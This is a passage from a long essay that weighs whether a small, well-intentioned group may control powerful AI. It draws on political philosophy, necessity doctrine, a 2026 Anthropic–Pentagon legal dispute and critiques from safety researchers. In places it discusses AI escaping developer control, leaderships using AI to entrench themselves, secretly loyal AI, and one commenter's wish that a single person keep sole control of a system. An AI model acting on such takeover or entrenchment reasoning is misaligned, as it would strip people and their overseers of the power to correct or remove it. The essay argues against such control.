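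Probably the strongest modern case is the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins by arguing that jurors would wrong a defendant if they ignored the evidence, could not understand it, or convicted him because they disliked him, and that the state should not enforce their verdict. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith by a competent one. He argues that electorates often fail this standard. One remedy he discusses is to keep universal voting but let a council of people who have passed a competence test veto laws.

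His principle lends real support to the argument from character when applied to AI. Suppose that most legislators don't understand how an AI system might escape its developers' control, and are about to vote on rules that could get millions of people killed. Those people could reasonably complain that nobody, even an elected legislator, should impose such a risk on them through ignorance.

But the competence principle can only disqualify decision-makers; it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide. If a jury convicts someone without listening to the evidence, he deserves a new trial, but a more competent spectator doesn't get to sentence him. The principle also applies to companies. A few dozen people who work in secret and own shares whose value depends on the outcome would struggle to satisfy it, since jurors with a financial stake in a verdict are disqualified however clever they are.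 Skill in AI engineering would not make them competent to decide how society should use AI.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. There are better and worse answers to political questions.
2. Some people are better than others at finding the better answers.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

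Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. He calls inferring the third from the others the expert/boss fallacy, because someone can be right about what you should do without being your boss. A doctor may know which diet would add ten years to a patient's life, but that doesn't give her the right to force him to follow it.

This only shows that a step is missing, and a defender might try to supply it. Estlund therefore adds that nobody has legitimate authority over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes crazy or vicious views, so a Nazi can't block a fair arrangement by objecting to it. But it includes a wide range of religious, moral and political outlooks, many of which must be mistaken because they contradict one another.

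Estlund argues that any particular list of wise rulers fails this test because qualified people disagree about who is wise. A devout Catholic and a secular socialist could both agree that an AI company's staff are honest and kind. The Catholic could still think the staff miss the most important truths about human life, and the socialist could think that working at a company worth $2 trillion had distorted the staff's sense of justice. Either could reasonably refuse to be governed by the staff.

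Estlund also objects to schemes like Mill's, which choose voters by their education. Educated people may share some bias that nobody has yet identified, and it could do more harm than their education does good. Reasonable suspicion of such a bias, even without proof, is enough to make the scheme unacceptable to some qualified people.

One reply is that democracy fails the same test, since some reasonable people would rather not be ruled by a majority they consider ignorant. Estlund answers that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that some people are better judges than others, so those who favor departing from equality must justify it. He also thinks fairness isn't enough, because flipping a coin would be fair, and that democratic decisions must tend to be better than random ones.

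Another reply is that the objection depends on who counts as qualified. If only people who recognise good judgement counted, everyone qualified would accept rule by the wise, and the objection would fail. But no government could be legitimate if nearly everyone counted. Estlund leaves the boundary partly open, which is a gap in his theory. Still, the gap weakens the argument from character more than it supports it, because the group that wants control would be drawing the boundary in its own favour.

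People accept unelected experts in some roles. Central bankers set interest rates, and air traffic controllers give orders that pilots obey. However, legislatures created those jobs, defined their limits and can abolish them. An AI company could hold a similar delegated role. The quality of its staff would be an excellent reason to choose it, but its right to decide would come from the delegation.

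### The kindly master

Philip Pettit is more concerned than Estlund with what it is like to live under someone else's power. His *Republicanism* (1997) describes a slave whose kind master never beats him, lets him live as he likes and will probably go on doing so. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because everything he does depends on his master's permission. He has to watch his master's moods and avoid giving offence. Pettit calls this domination, and the master's good character does not remove it.

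The objection to the argument from character is that sole command of a powerful AI would give a group unchecked power over everyone else the AI could harm. For Pettit, being free means living under nobody's unchecked power, so those people would be unfree even if the group were perfectly benevolent and never used its power against them. He thinks government needn't be domination, because citizens who share control over a government's power can be subject to it without being at its mercy.

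The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have challenged the first step. They think a person is less free the more likely others are to stop him from doing things. A master who is almost certain never to interfere leaves his slave with many options, so on their view the slave is freer than Pettit allows. If premise 3 were true and the group's goodwill were permanent, no one would have much to fear.

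Pettit replied that this makes freedom too easy to get. A slave could become freer just by flattering his master until the master was unlikely to interfere, but that would not be liberation. This seems right about flattery, though Carter and Kramer can answer that a slave who has to flatter his master can't speak his mind, which their view also counts as a loss of freedom. The two sides may disagree less about real cases than about how to describe them. People living under a single AI developer would probably start to censor themselves long before it punished anybody.

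Thomas Simpson raises a harder problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). In any society, a large enough group could combine to crush an individual. If power that others could use is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, and democracy can't prevent this. Pettit needs a way to distinguish a possible mob from an actual master. The most promising one is that a mob would have to organise first, and many of its members might refuse. A company with sole command of an AI workforce wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation, so it would be much closer to the master than to the mob.

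Someone can agree with Pettit completely and still prefer a kindly master to a catastrophe that kills everyone. His argument shows that domination is a serious wrong even when the master has good character, but a defender of the group's control could accept that wrong for the sake of safety.

### Popper's question and control that can't be undone

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that political philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He thought Plato had been wrong to start with the question of who should rule, and complained that philosophers kept asking it and giving answers nobody could argue with, such as "the best" or "the wisest". He doubted that rulers had often been above average, morally or intellectually, and thought it sensible to prepare for the worst ones while trying to get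 the best. He thought the most important difference between governments was whether people could get rid of them without bloodshed.

Popper could accept that somebody still has to rule, and that voters who can remove a bad leader can also remove a good one. He claims that voters can usually correct a mistaken removal at the next election, but not a mistake about permanent rulers.

Control of a powerful AI might be permanent. A leadership that no longer needed human soldiers and officials could train its systems to resist anyone who tried to replace it. People therefore have to answer Popper's question before a group takes control, because they may be unable to act on the answer afterwards.

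It is possible to work out roughly when an exceptional group would be worth the risk. Take two invented options. The first gives an exceptional group permanent control, with an 80% chance that it rules well for ever and a 20% chance that it rules badly for ever. The second starts with an ordinary leadership, which has only a 50% chance of ruling well. If it rules badly, people try to replace it with another ordinary leadership, and they keep the first good one they find. But each bad leadership has some chance, *e*, of using the AI to entrench itself before anyone can remove it. The chance *P* that a bad leadership ends up in permanent control is then

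P = 0.5 × (e + (1 − e) × P), which gives P = e ÷ (1 + e).

If *e* is 5%, *P* is about 4.8%, so the ordinary leaderships are much safer in the long run than the exceptional group. If *e* is 25%, *P* is 20% and the two options are equally likely to end badly. If *e* is above 25%, the exceptional group is safer.

So Popper's advice isn't always right, because it depends on being able to remove those in power. If a technology makes entrenchment easy, Plato's question of who should rule matters again. But *e* depends partly on what people choose. Legislators could require that people outside the company hold the means to shut its systems down, or that its authority lapse on a fixed date unless an outside body renews it. Reducing *e* from 25% to 5% in this example would help about as much as finding a group with a 95% chance of ruling well for ever, and nobody knows how to find such a group.

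### When nobody available has a right to control

The strongest reply to all these objections is an appeal to necessity. Perhaps no group has a right to control powerful AI, but someone will control it anyway. If the alternatives are a reckless company and a dictatorship, both just as illegitimate as the best group, it seems perverse for that group to stand aside. This reply uses premise 1 to bypass premise 6.

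Necessity sometimes permits people to do what they would otherwise have no right to do, but only particular acts under particular conditions. Doctors and sailors have had to work out what those conditions are.

In a 1989 English case, the judge Lord Goff explained when a doctor may treat someone who can't consent. It must be impracticable to ask the patient, and the treatment must be what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests. A doctor may not act if a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or if the patient is known to object. If the patient will soon wake up, the doctor should do only what can't wait.

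These limits apply even to excellent doctors. In a Canadian case, an emergency doctor, David Shulman, gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, although she carried a card refusing transfusions because she was a Jehovah's Witness. He may well have saved her life, and the courts did not doubt his skill or good faith. But in 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against him, because being correct about her medical interests did not entitle him to overrule her refusal.

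A ship's officer who takes over from a captain faces stricter conditions, because the captain is usually awake and giving orders. Under US Navy regulations, the officer must be next in line for command and unable to reach a common superior. It must be obvious that leaving the captain in charge would do serious and irretrievable harm. The officer must have investigated as thoroughly as circumstances allow, must be certain that the captain isn't following secret instructions, and must reach a conclusion that any prudent, experienced officer would share. The officer then has to report everything. These conditions don't let a junior officer take command just because he would be a better captain.

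Now suppose that a developer finds that it alone has powerful AI, with its nearest rival six months behind.

| | Emergency doctor | Officer relieving a captain | Developer that alone has powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not ask someone else? | The patient is unconscious | Superiors are out of reach | Others may be slow, or may misuse the AI |
| Who created the emergency? | Usually someone else | Usually the captain | Partly the developer |
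| Who can end the arrangement? | The patient, on waking | A superior | Perhaps nobody |
| Who judges it afterwards? | Courts and medical regulators | Naval authorities | Any court the developer still has to obey |

The developer does badly on every row, starting with the fact that the people it would be deciding for are awake. Writing in Daily Maverick, the business professor Steven Boykey Sidley argues that if a system shapes billions of lives, the public has a legitimate claim on how it is governed, though he admits he has no idea what people would vote on. A developer could not consult eight billion people in a week, but it could tell legislatures, courts and several governments what it had built. If it kept the system secret instead, it could not reasonably defend deciding alone on the grounds that nobody else was able to decide.

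A company that joined the race to build powerful AI because such AI was coming anyway also helped to create the emergency. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, restricts the defence of necessity for people who recklessly brought about the situation they were responding to. A driver who knocks someone down should still stop the bleeding, but he has no claim to supervise the victim's recovery. Similarly, the company may have a duty to contain what it has built, but helping to create the danger gives it no special claim to decide what happens next.

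A developer in this position can't avoid having some control, so it needs to know how it may use that control. Necessity would justify protecting the system from theft, refusing to release it, warning people about it and perhaps using it to repair security flaws that others could exploit. These actions keep the situation from getting worse while somebody with a better claim takes over. Necessity wouldn't justify using the AI to reorganise the economy or choose a government, just as an emergency that allows a surgeon to stop a patient's bleeding doesn't also allow cosmetic surgery.

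The hardest case is a rival about to switch on a system that the developer believes will kill everyone. If the belief is correct and there is no time to persuade anybody, disabling the rival's computers might be permissible, just as it can be permissible to tackle a man about to throw a grenade. But the developer would need evidence that outsiders would also find compelling, and disabling the computers wouldn't entitle it to keep control of the rival's laboratory.

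A rule that lets the best group take control in an emergency applies in practice to every group that thinks it is the best. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes how the risk of a mistake grows with the number of groups that can each act alone. If five well-meaning developers could each act alone, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an emergency justified taking control, the chance that at least one would make that mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, assuming independent errors.

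The danger from powerful AI might continue for as long as anybody can build it, so a developer that justified its control by necessity could always say that the emergency wasn't over. But a long emergency weakens the claim of whoever happened to be there at the start, because it gives everyone else time to organise. When a patient stays unconscious for months, for example, relatives, courts or appointed representatives take over the larger decisions from the doctor who was on duty the first night.

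In the Roman republic, a consul could appoint a dictator to deal with a particular crisis, normally for no more than six months. For about three centuries, dictators generally gave up power as expected. But Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The earlier dictators did not appoint themselves, and afterwards they had to live among citizens who could prosecute them.

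A defensible claim of necessity would need similar terms. The developer would have to disclose what it had and what it was doing, do only what was needed to prevent the immediate harm, accept an end date that only outsiders could extend, and submit to judgement afterwards. If it had good reason to think its own government would use the AI to seize power, it could hand decisions to a legislature, a court or several governments together, or shut the system down if none of them could act. These terms are demanding, and a rival might exploit the delay. But a developer that refused all of them would be claiming much more control than necessity could justify.

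### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is a difficult test of these ideas. A private company used its own values to limit what an elected government could do with AI. Each side accused the other of claiming power it had no right to.

According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, always under Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing surveillance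 law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the label and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the American people and their commander-in-chief, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

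Hegseth's argument is close to Estlund's. Anthropic's staff may understand Claude better than any general does, and may have better values too, but that doesn't make them the general's boss. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but voters can't dismiss Amodei. If every supplier of important technology set conditions on how the country could defend itself, elected officials would need permission from many private companies. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything.

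The Pentagon also had a practical worry. The defence official Emil Michael said in a March interview, quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, that his department had realised it depended on one provider who wanted to insert its "policy preferences in the middle of an operation". He later told the court that Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time if an operation needed an exception to one of the two limits. A right to approve individual operations would have given Anthropic much more control than a general rule known in advance.

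Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to sell something is different from ruling people. The company told the Pentagon what it would not supply and offered to help it stop using Claude. The two limits existed only in a contract. According to evidence in the California case, Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the military had it. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance while the same limits were in place.

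Popper's question also partly supports Anthropic. A government that can watch all its citizens can find and intimidate the people who might vote it out, so limiting mass surveillance helps voters keep the power to remove their rulers. Fully autonomous weapons could likewise replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Pettit would worry at least as much about domination by a state with such tools as about domination by a supplier. And winning an election gives a president the legal powers of his office, but doesn't entitle him to every company's help.

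These arguments support having the limits, but they don't show that Anthropic should set them. Congress could ban AI-enabled mass surveillance for every supplier, and voters could hold Congress responsible. A company's limits apply only to its own products and last only as long as it wants them to. Reason reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement allowing "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon could get from OpenAI much of what Anthropic had refused.

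An ordinary right to turn down a contract starts to look like control when the buyer has no other supplier, so Anthropic's power depended on how easily the Pentagon could replace it. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from, but Michael said the department was dependent on Anthropic, which would have made the company's veto strong. Both could have been true over different periods, since a department can switch suppliers within months but not in the middle of a war.

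The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of "trust". She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not use a law about sabotage to make an example of a critic. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

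On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other law, which Congress passed in 2018. The court held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. Judge Lin had read similar evidence differently. In her account, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic had quickly worked to fix the problem, and Amodei had confirmed that he had no objection to the operation.

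The appeals court's treatment of character bears on premise 6. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and considered balancing the risks of using Claude a job for the President and the Secretary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that she thought the 2018 law, like the one in the California case, applied only to suppliers with malicious intent.

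On Henderson's reading, a supplier's motives would matter legally, but only as a protection against punishment. If she is right, Anthropic's good intentions would stop the government from treating it as a saboteur for openly refusing certain work, but they would give it no authority over the military. That position is much easier to defend than premise 6.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, which applies Pettit's objection to the state. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days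 later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several panel rulings that favoured the executive. A rehearing could settle whether the Pentagon used the 2018 law correctly, but Congress would still have to decide which uses of military AI should be legal.

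## Why some advocates have withdrawn the argument

Several people who once made the argument from character, or worked as if it were true, have withdrawn some or all of it. They came to doubt things the argument depends on, such as whether people would keep their good intentions in a secret race, or whether anyone could build safe AI in time. Hardly any of them decided that their group's members were bad people.

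### Kokotajlo and the "good guys"

Kokotajlo used to think that good people should reach AGI first and that openness would be bad for humanity. He reasoned that if developers announced their progress, rivals would race, and the winner might be someone who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power. He withdrew both views in April 2025, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

He had come to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, so secrecy would hardly slow them down. He also expected the Chinese government to find out whatever an American company hid from the public. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

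His other reason concerns premise 3, that good traits will last once the group has power. He now expects the arrival of AGI to be so chaotic that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power". He worried that the people he had trusted would have a superhuman AI that could help them take over the government, and that very few outsiders would know enough to object. He did not say that any of these people had turned out to be bad.

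Kokotajlo expects the leaders of such a project to tell the White House about it, whether their motives are good or bad. If they hid it from the president, a whistleblower could get the project shut down, but a president already involved would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Outsiders therefore couldn't treat a company's cooperation with the government as evidence of good character, since power-hungry leaders would cooperate too.

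Bad character is only a small part of what worries him. He gave a probability of about 5% that the AI would do exactly what its creators intended but their selfishness or recklessness would spoil the result. He thought it much more likely that the AI would have unintended flaws and that the few people in charge would fail to notice them, partly because they wanted to believe they had not taken huge risks.

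Kokotajlo now wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and to watch the people making the hard decisions, without letting terrorists get copies of the models. Company heads would start by promising not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached a set score on certain tests, companies would publish their internal systems' best results and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study those systems under heavy monitoring. They would also publish their full case for thinking the systems safe, which employees could criticise in public without asking permission. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the companies' work.

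These measures would let outsiders inspect and warn, but not veto. Kokotajlo admits that the "same tiny group of biased people" would still make the important decisions, though after hearing from many more critics.

One commenter objected that publishing so much would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. Another replied that this explains why no company would do it alone, but a rule requiring it of every company might still make the world safer. They added that people in the industry mostly know what their rivals are doing anyway.

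The commenter who had argued that somebody must choose the first superhuman system's goals doubted that openness would change this. If the developers told the president, he would take control. If they tried to organise a democratic decision, the government would subvert it, or a flawed process would produce an almost random result. The commenter thought the basic problem was that nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of billions of people. That left three options: hoping that a small group acts well, relying on an unstable process such as a flawed election, or stopping AI development and finding slower ways to make people more intelligent. Someone else suggested pausing until researchers had found a fair way to combine preferences and legislators had made it law. The first commenter asked who would carry out that plan.

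The question is a good one, and openness alone doesn't answer it. But voters can at least correct a bad election later if the system's goals remain open to change, an advantage over a small group's private choice that the commenter doesn't recognize. A small group's power would also depend on how many projects governments allow.

### One AGI project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper compares a single project closely tied to the US government with several competing ones.

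A single project would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside it might still compete, and China might speed up in response. Competition also has some benefits, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and want to seem more responsible than their rivals. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but also a more tempting target.

The main drawback of a single project would be concentrated power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, such as an attempt to make an AI secretly loyal to one person. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives everybody else some of the same abilities. The designers of a single project could require it to share access and accept checks and balances. But the project could later stop sharing, because a monopoly doesn't have to sell access to survive, as a company with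 competitors does.

Forethought concluded that a single project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but stressed that this conclusion was very uncertain. Its researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. The researchers also thought that how a single project is designed, or what rules govern several, matters more than how many projects there are.

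They denied that a single project is inevitable. High costs may drive out most competitors but still leave more than one. Suppose that developing AGI costs each company $100 billion and the total market is worth $250 billion. Two companies that split the market would each receive $125 billion and still make a profit. One company might pull far ahead once its AI could do AI research. To prevent this, a government could force the leader to sell to its rivals models trained with about a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

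If such rules worked, Kokotajlo's alternative would be realistic, and no group could justify taking sole control by saying that somebody was bound to have it. But a government would have to impose the rules before the leader became too powerful to be forced to obey them.

### Ngo on a community that "lost any moral right"

In 2024, Ngo called the AI safety community structurally power-seeking. In *What just happened?* (2026), he wrote that people working on alignment had "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He was partly criticising himself. He had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and said he had joined OpenAI largely for the money, prestige and closeness to power. He was horrified to find that he had once downvoted an online post criticising AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

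Many alignment researchers believed that they could make safety research advance faster than AI's abilities, and that working inside the leading companies would help. Ngo thinks they mostly did the reverse. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, though not necessarily the worst possible outcome. He is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, but he argues that people who pessimize can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them accountable. This is an objection to premise 4, that an organisation with good members will make good decisions.

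Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. Christiano and other safety researchers there trained models on people's ratings of their answers, as a first step towards supervising much more capable systems. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, partly because he thought safety research needed stronger models. Another team taught a model to look things up on the web, and a colleague argued that this would make it more honest. That model was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI after its launch in 2022.

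According to Ngo, DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. Irving helped start the company's first large language model, then led work on a chatbot trained on human ratings. Anthropic's first paper presented its general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was inventing the product it proposed to make safe.

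Safety researchers had important roles in developing ChatGPT-like systems at all three companies. Many justified the work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, but Ngo points out that this other person was often another safety researcher with the same excuse. They each thought a race was inevitable, and their combined work helped create it.

Ngo also criticises an argument that made almost any progress look safe. It holds that if developers hold back now, easy improvements will pile up until somebody makes them all at once, so it is better to make them gradually. This could be true of better algorithms if a shortage of chips still limited progress later. But people applied the argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. Altman used it to defend faster research. Ngo was shocked when he later heard that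 Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would ease the shortage that the argument relied on.

Ngo doesn't think all these people were lying. Someone who judges a plan by its effects on the distant future can usually imagine a future in which whatever they already wanted to do helps. He says colleagues who noticed were often too charitable, or too afraid of powerful people, to say so in public.

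He still thinks more highly of alignment researchers than of most people in AI. He wrote that they consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, and that he was not calling them "unusually unethical". He knew of no comparable community that could hold this much power without being corrupted, though he thought some were wise enough to avoid holding it. So he accepts much of premise 2, that the group's members are better than the alternatives, but rejects the conclusion.

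The word "lost" suggests that the community once had a moral right to seek power. Estlund would say that good character never gives a group authority over others, whatever its record. Ngo's objection is weaker, because a group with a better record could overcome it. He does not mind people who care about alignment gaining power, provided that they are honest about it and have enough integrity. He also thinks the community has judged integrity badly by relying on donations and other altruistic sacrifices, and that a willingness to criticise powerful people when few others will is much better evidence.

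### Replies from the people Ngo criticised

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He said he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown that they had. Making AI systems do what people want nearly always makes them easier to sell, so safety research could speed up the industry and still do more good than harm. He thought today's systems could have been much worse. For example, they might not have written out their reasoning in words that people can monitor.

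Marks does not justify his work by saying that Anthropic should win. He compared it to the work of engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it by imagining a peace movement before the First World War whose leaders joined weapons laboratories. In his scenario, nobody could eventually tell which members wanted peace and which wanted an excuse to build weapons.

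Marks told people who want to improve the world that speeding up their favourite developer is very unlikely to be the best way to do it. He has generally found Anthropic's leaders reasonable when safety staff ask for things, but added that if they had tricked him, they would probably trick newcomers too. He thereby acknowledged a weakness in premise 5, that outsiders can know a group's character, since even a senior employee can't be sure of it.

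Another commenter objected to the word "pessimization", which they thought should mean doing worse than nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research scores 5 out of 10 when AI reaches a certain level of ability. It would have scored 2 if the community had never existed, and 8 if its members had done nothing but safety research. In that case, the community would have done better than nothing. Someone more sympathetic to Ngo agreed it was implausible that the community as a whole had made safety worse than if it had never existed. But they thought it had plausibly done worse than it would have by following simpler strategies, such as staying out of AI companies.

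Ngo also corrected some of his evidence. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a 2020 paper that showed how language models improve with scale and helped persuade other researchers that AGI was plausible. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the criticism, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the team's leader. If someone with Ngo's connections can misread a leader, the public will find it even harder to judge one.

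Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, pointed out that integrity brings little reward. In early 2023 his group had ideas for making language models more capable, such as letting them think in writing, and chose not to publish them. The group got no credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and getting funding. By contrast, Kokotajlo is well known for the way he left OpenAI. Someone with even more integrity and foresight might never have joined, and few people would have heard of them. So the people whose integrity outsiders can recognise may often be those who sought power first.

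The replies cast doubt on the claim that safety researchers did more harm than good. They do much less to answer Ngo's complaint that the researchers' reasons were suspiciously convenient, because people can deceive themselves about their motives and still do useful work.

### MIRI's call for a halt

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, once wanted a small team to build a Friendly AI, but it now wants governments to stop everyone from building superhuman AI. Its documents show that it lost hope of solving the technical problem in time, but not that it came to distrust its own motives.

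In 2017 Yudkowsky listed what an AGI project would need to be safe. One requirement was that its leaders understand alignment deeply. He thought that, as things stood, this essentially meant "trusting me or Nate Soares". Soares was then MIRI's executive director. This version of the argument from character stresses judgement more than kindness.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that a research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. A year later, in Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough, so it would try to persuade governments to agree to a halt until people understood AI systems far better.

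Yudkowsky and Soares applied the same reasoning to everyone in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that any group that builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. If they are right, a group's good values make no difference, because nobody can make the system obey. MIRI therefore stopped claiming, as it had under premise 2, that it had sufficient ability. It did not say that power would corrupt its staff, or that they would have no right to control a system that worked. A technical breakthrough could in principle revive the argument.

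Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's 2022 essay focused too much on whether researchers were on track and too little on the people and incentives pushing them the wrong way. Someone would have to enforce a worldwide halt. Ngo admires the courage of people who campaign for a pause, but thinks they don't reliably distinguish plans that would concentrate power in something like a dictatorship from those that wouldn't.

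### What Altman and Amodei have taken back

Altman and Amodei have both said that people should not have to trust one person or company with powerful AI. They have only partly withdrawn the argument, because both still run their companies.

When an interviewer asked Altman in June 2023 why people should trust him, he said they shouldn't, and that nobody should trust any one person with AI. He said it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that the board should eventually become democratic. He was saying that his own character was not enough, and offering an institution as the safeguard. The board fired him five months later, but he was back within days. By September 2026 he was asking the public to have faith in the whole industry.

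When CBS asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said that no one had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making these decisions. His reason concerns premise 6, that a group of good character may hold control. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might eventually contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are slow.

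In September 2026 CBS asked him whether he would give the technology to the government. According to the newsletter Obsolete, he said he might give it to "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He then said he was not sure about handing it over, but favoured "some kind of joint governance" by democracies, which he said would take years to create.

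The issue came up again in November, when Axios reported that people inside Anthropic commonly believed humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. It also described an old company slide with a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had constantly argued that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI.

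A writer for Obsolete objected that Amodei will keep control until joint governance is set up. Amodei has said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If it did, and joint governance took five years from September 2026 to set up, the companies would have powerful AI for about four years without it. The writer also argued that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. He asked Amodei several questions, including whether any public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour, and had received no answer when he published.

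The writer assumes, without offering evidence, that voters would say no. Amodei also has a fair reason not to hand everything to one government, especially after his company's dispute with the Pentagon, and no joint body of democracies exists that could take over. But this only explains why he can't hand over control today. In these statements he did not say when, or on what conditions, he would have to. Meanwhile, the founders' special share lets them keep a majority of the votes on most matters.

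### Those who still want good people in charge

Anthropic still describes its place at the frontier as a calculated bet on safety-focused developers. One of the commenters who disagreed with Ngo argued bluntly that somebody is going to build AI, and it had better be people who are afraid of what might go wrong. If they all quit, the commenter said, only people without that fear will be left. The commenter also argued that if everyone worried about extinction had stayed away from AI companies for the past 15 years, Google, Facebook and the universities would still have made progress, and campaigners would have had no warnings from company leaders to quote to legislators.

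This is a reasonable argument for having worried people inside AI companies, where they can object and warn the public, but a much weaker one for letting them decide alone. Ngo answered that the community has been too quick to believe people who say they care about extinction, and should have checked whether that concern guides their decisions.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay hoped that Ilya Sutskever's company would get ahead and that Sutskever would have sole control of the final system, keeping it from the US executive branch for the last week or two while he trained it to serve humanity. The commenter thought this would improve the chance of a tolerable outcome by only a few percentage points. Sutskever had objected in 2017 to giving Musk that kind of control.

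Other people value Anthropic because they expect it to support an industry-wide pause. Ngo imagines its leaders deciding that they shouldn't give up much to support one, because they are so altruistic that the world would suffer if they lost ground. Leaders who thought this way would always have a reason to gain more power before using it for the good they had promised. Anthropic's pause in 2026 suggests that its leaders will give up some ground, though only a few weeks' worth so far.
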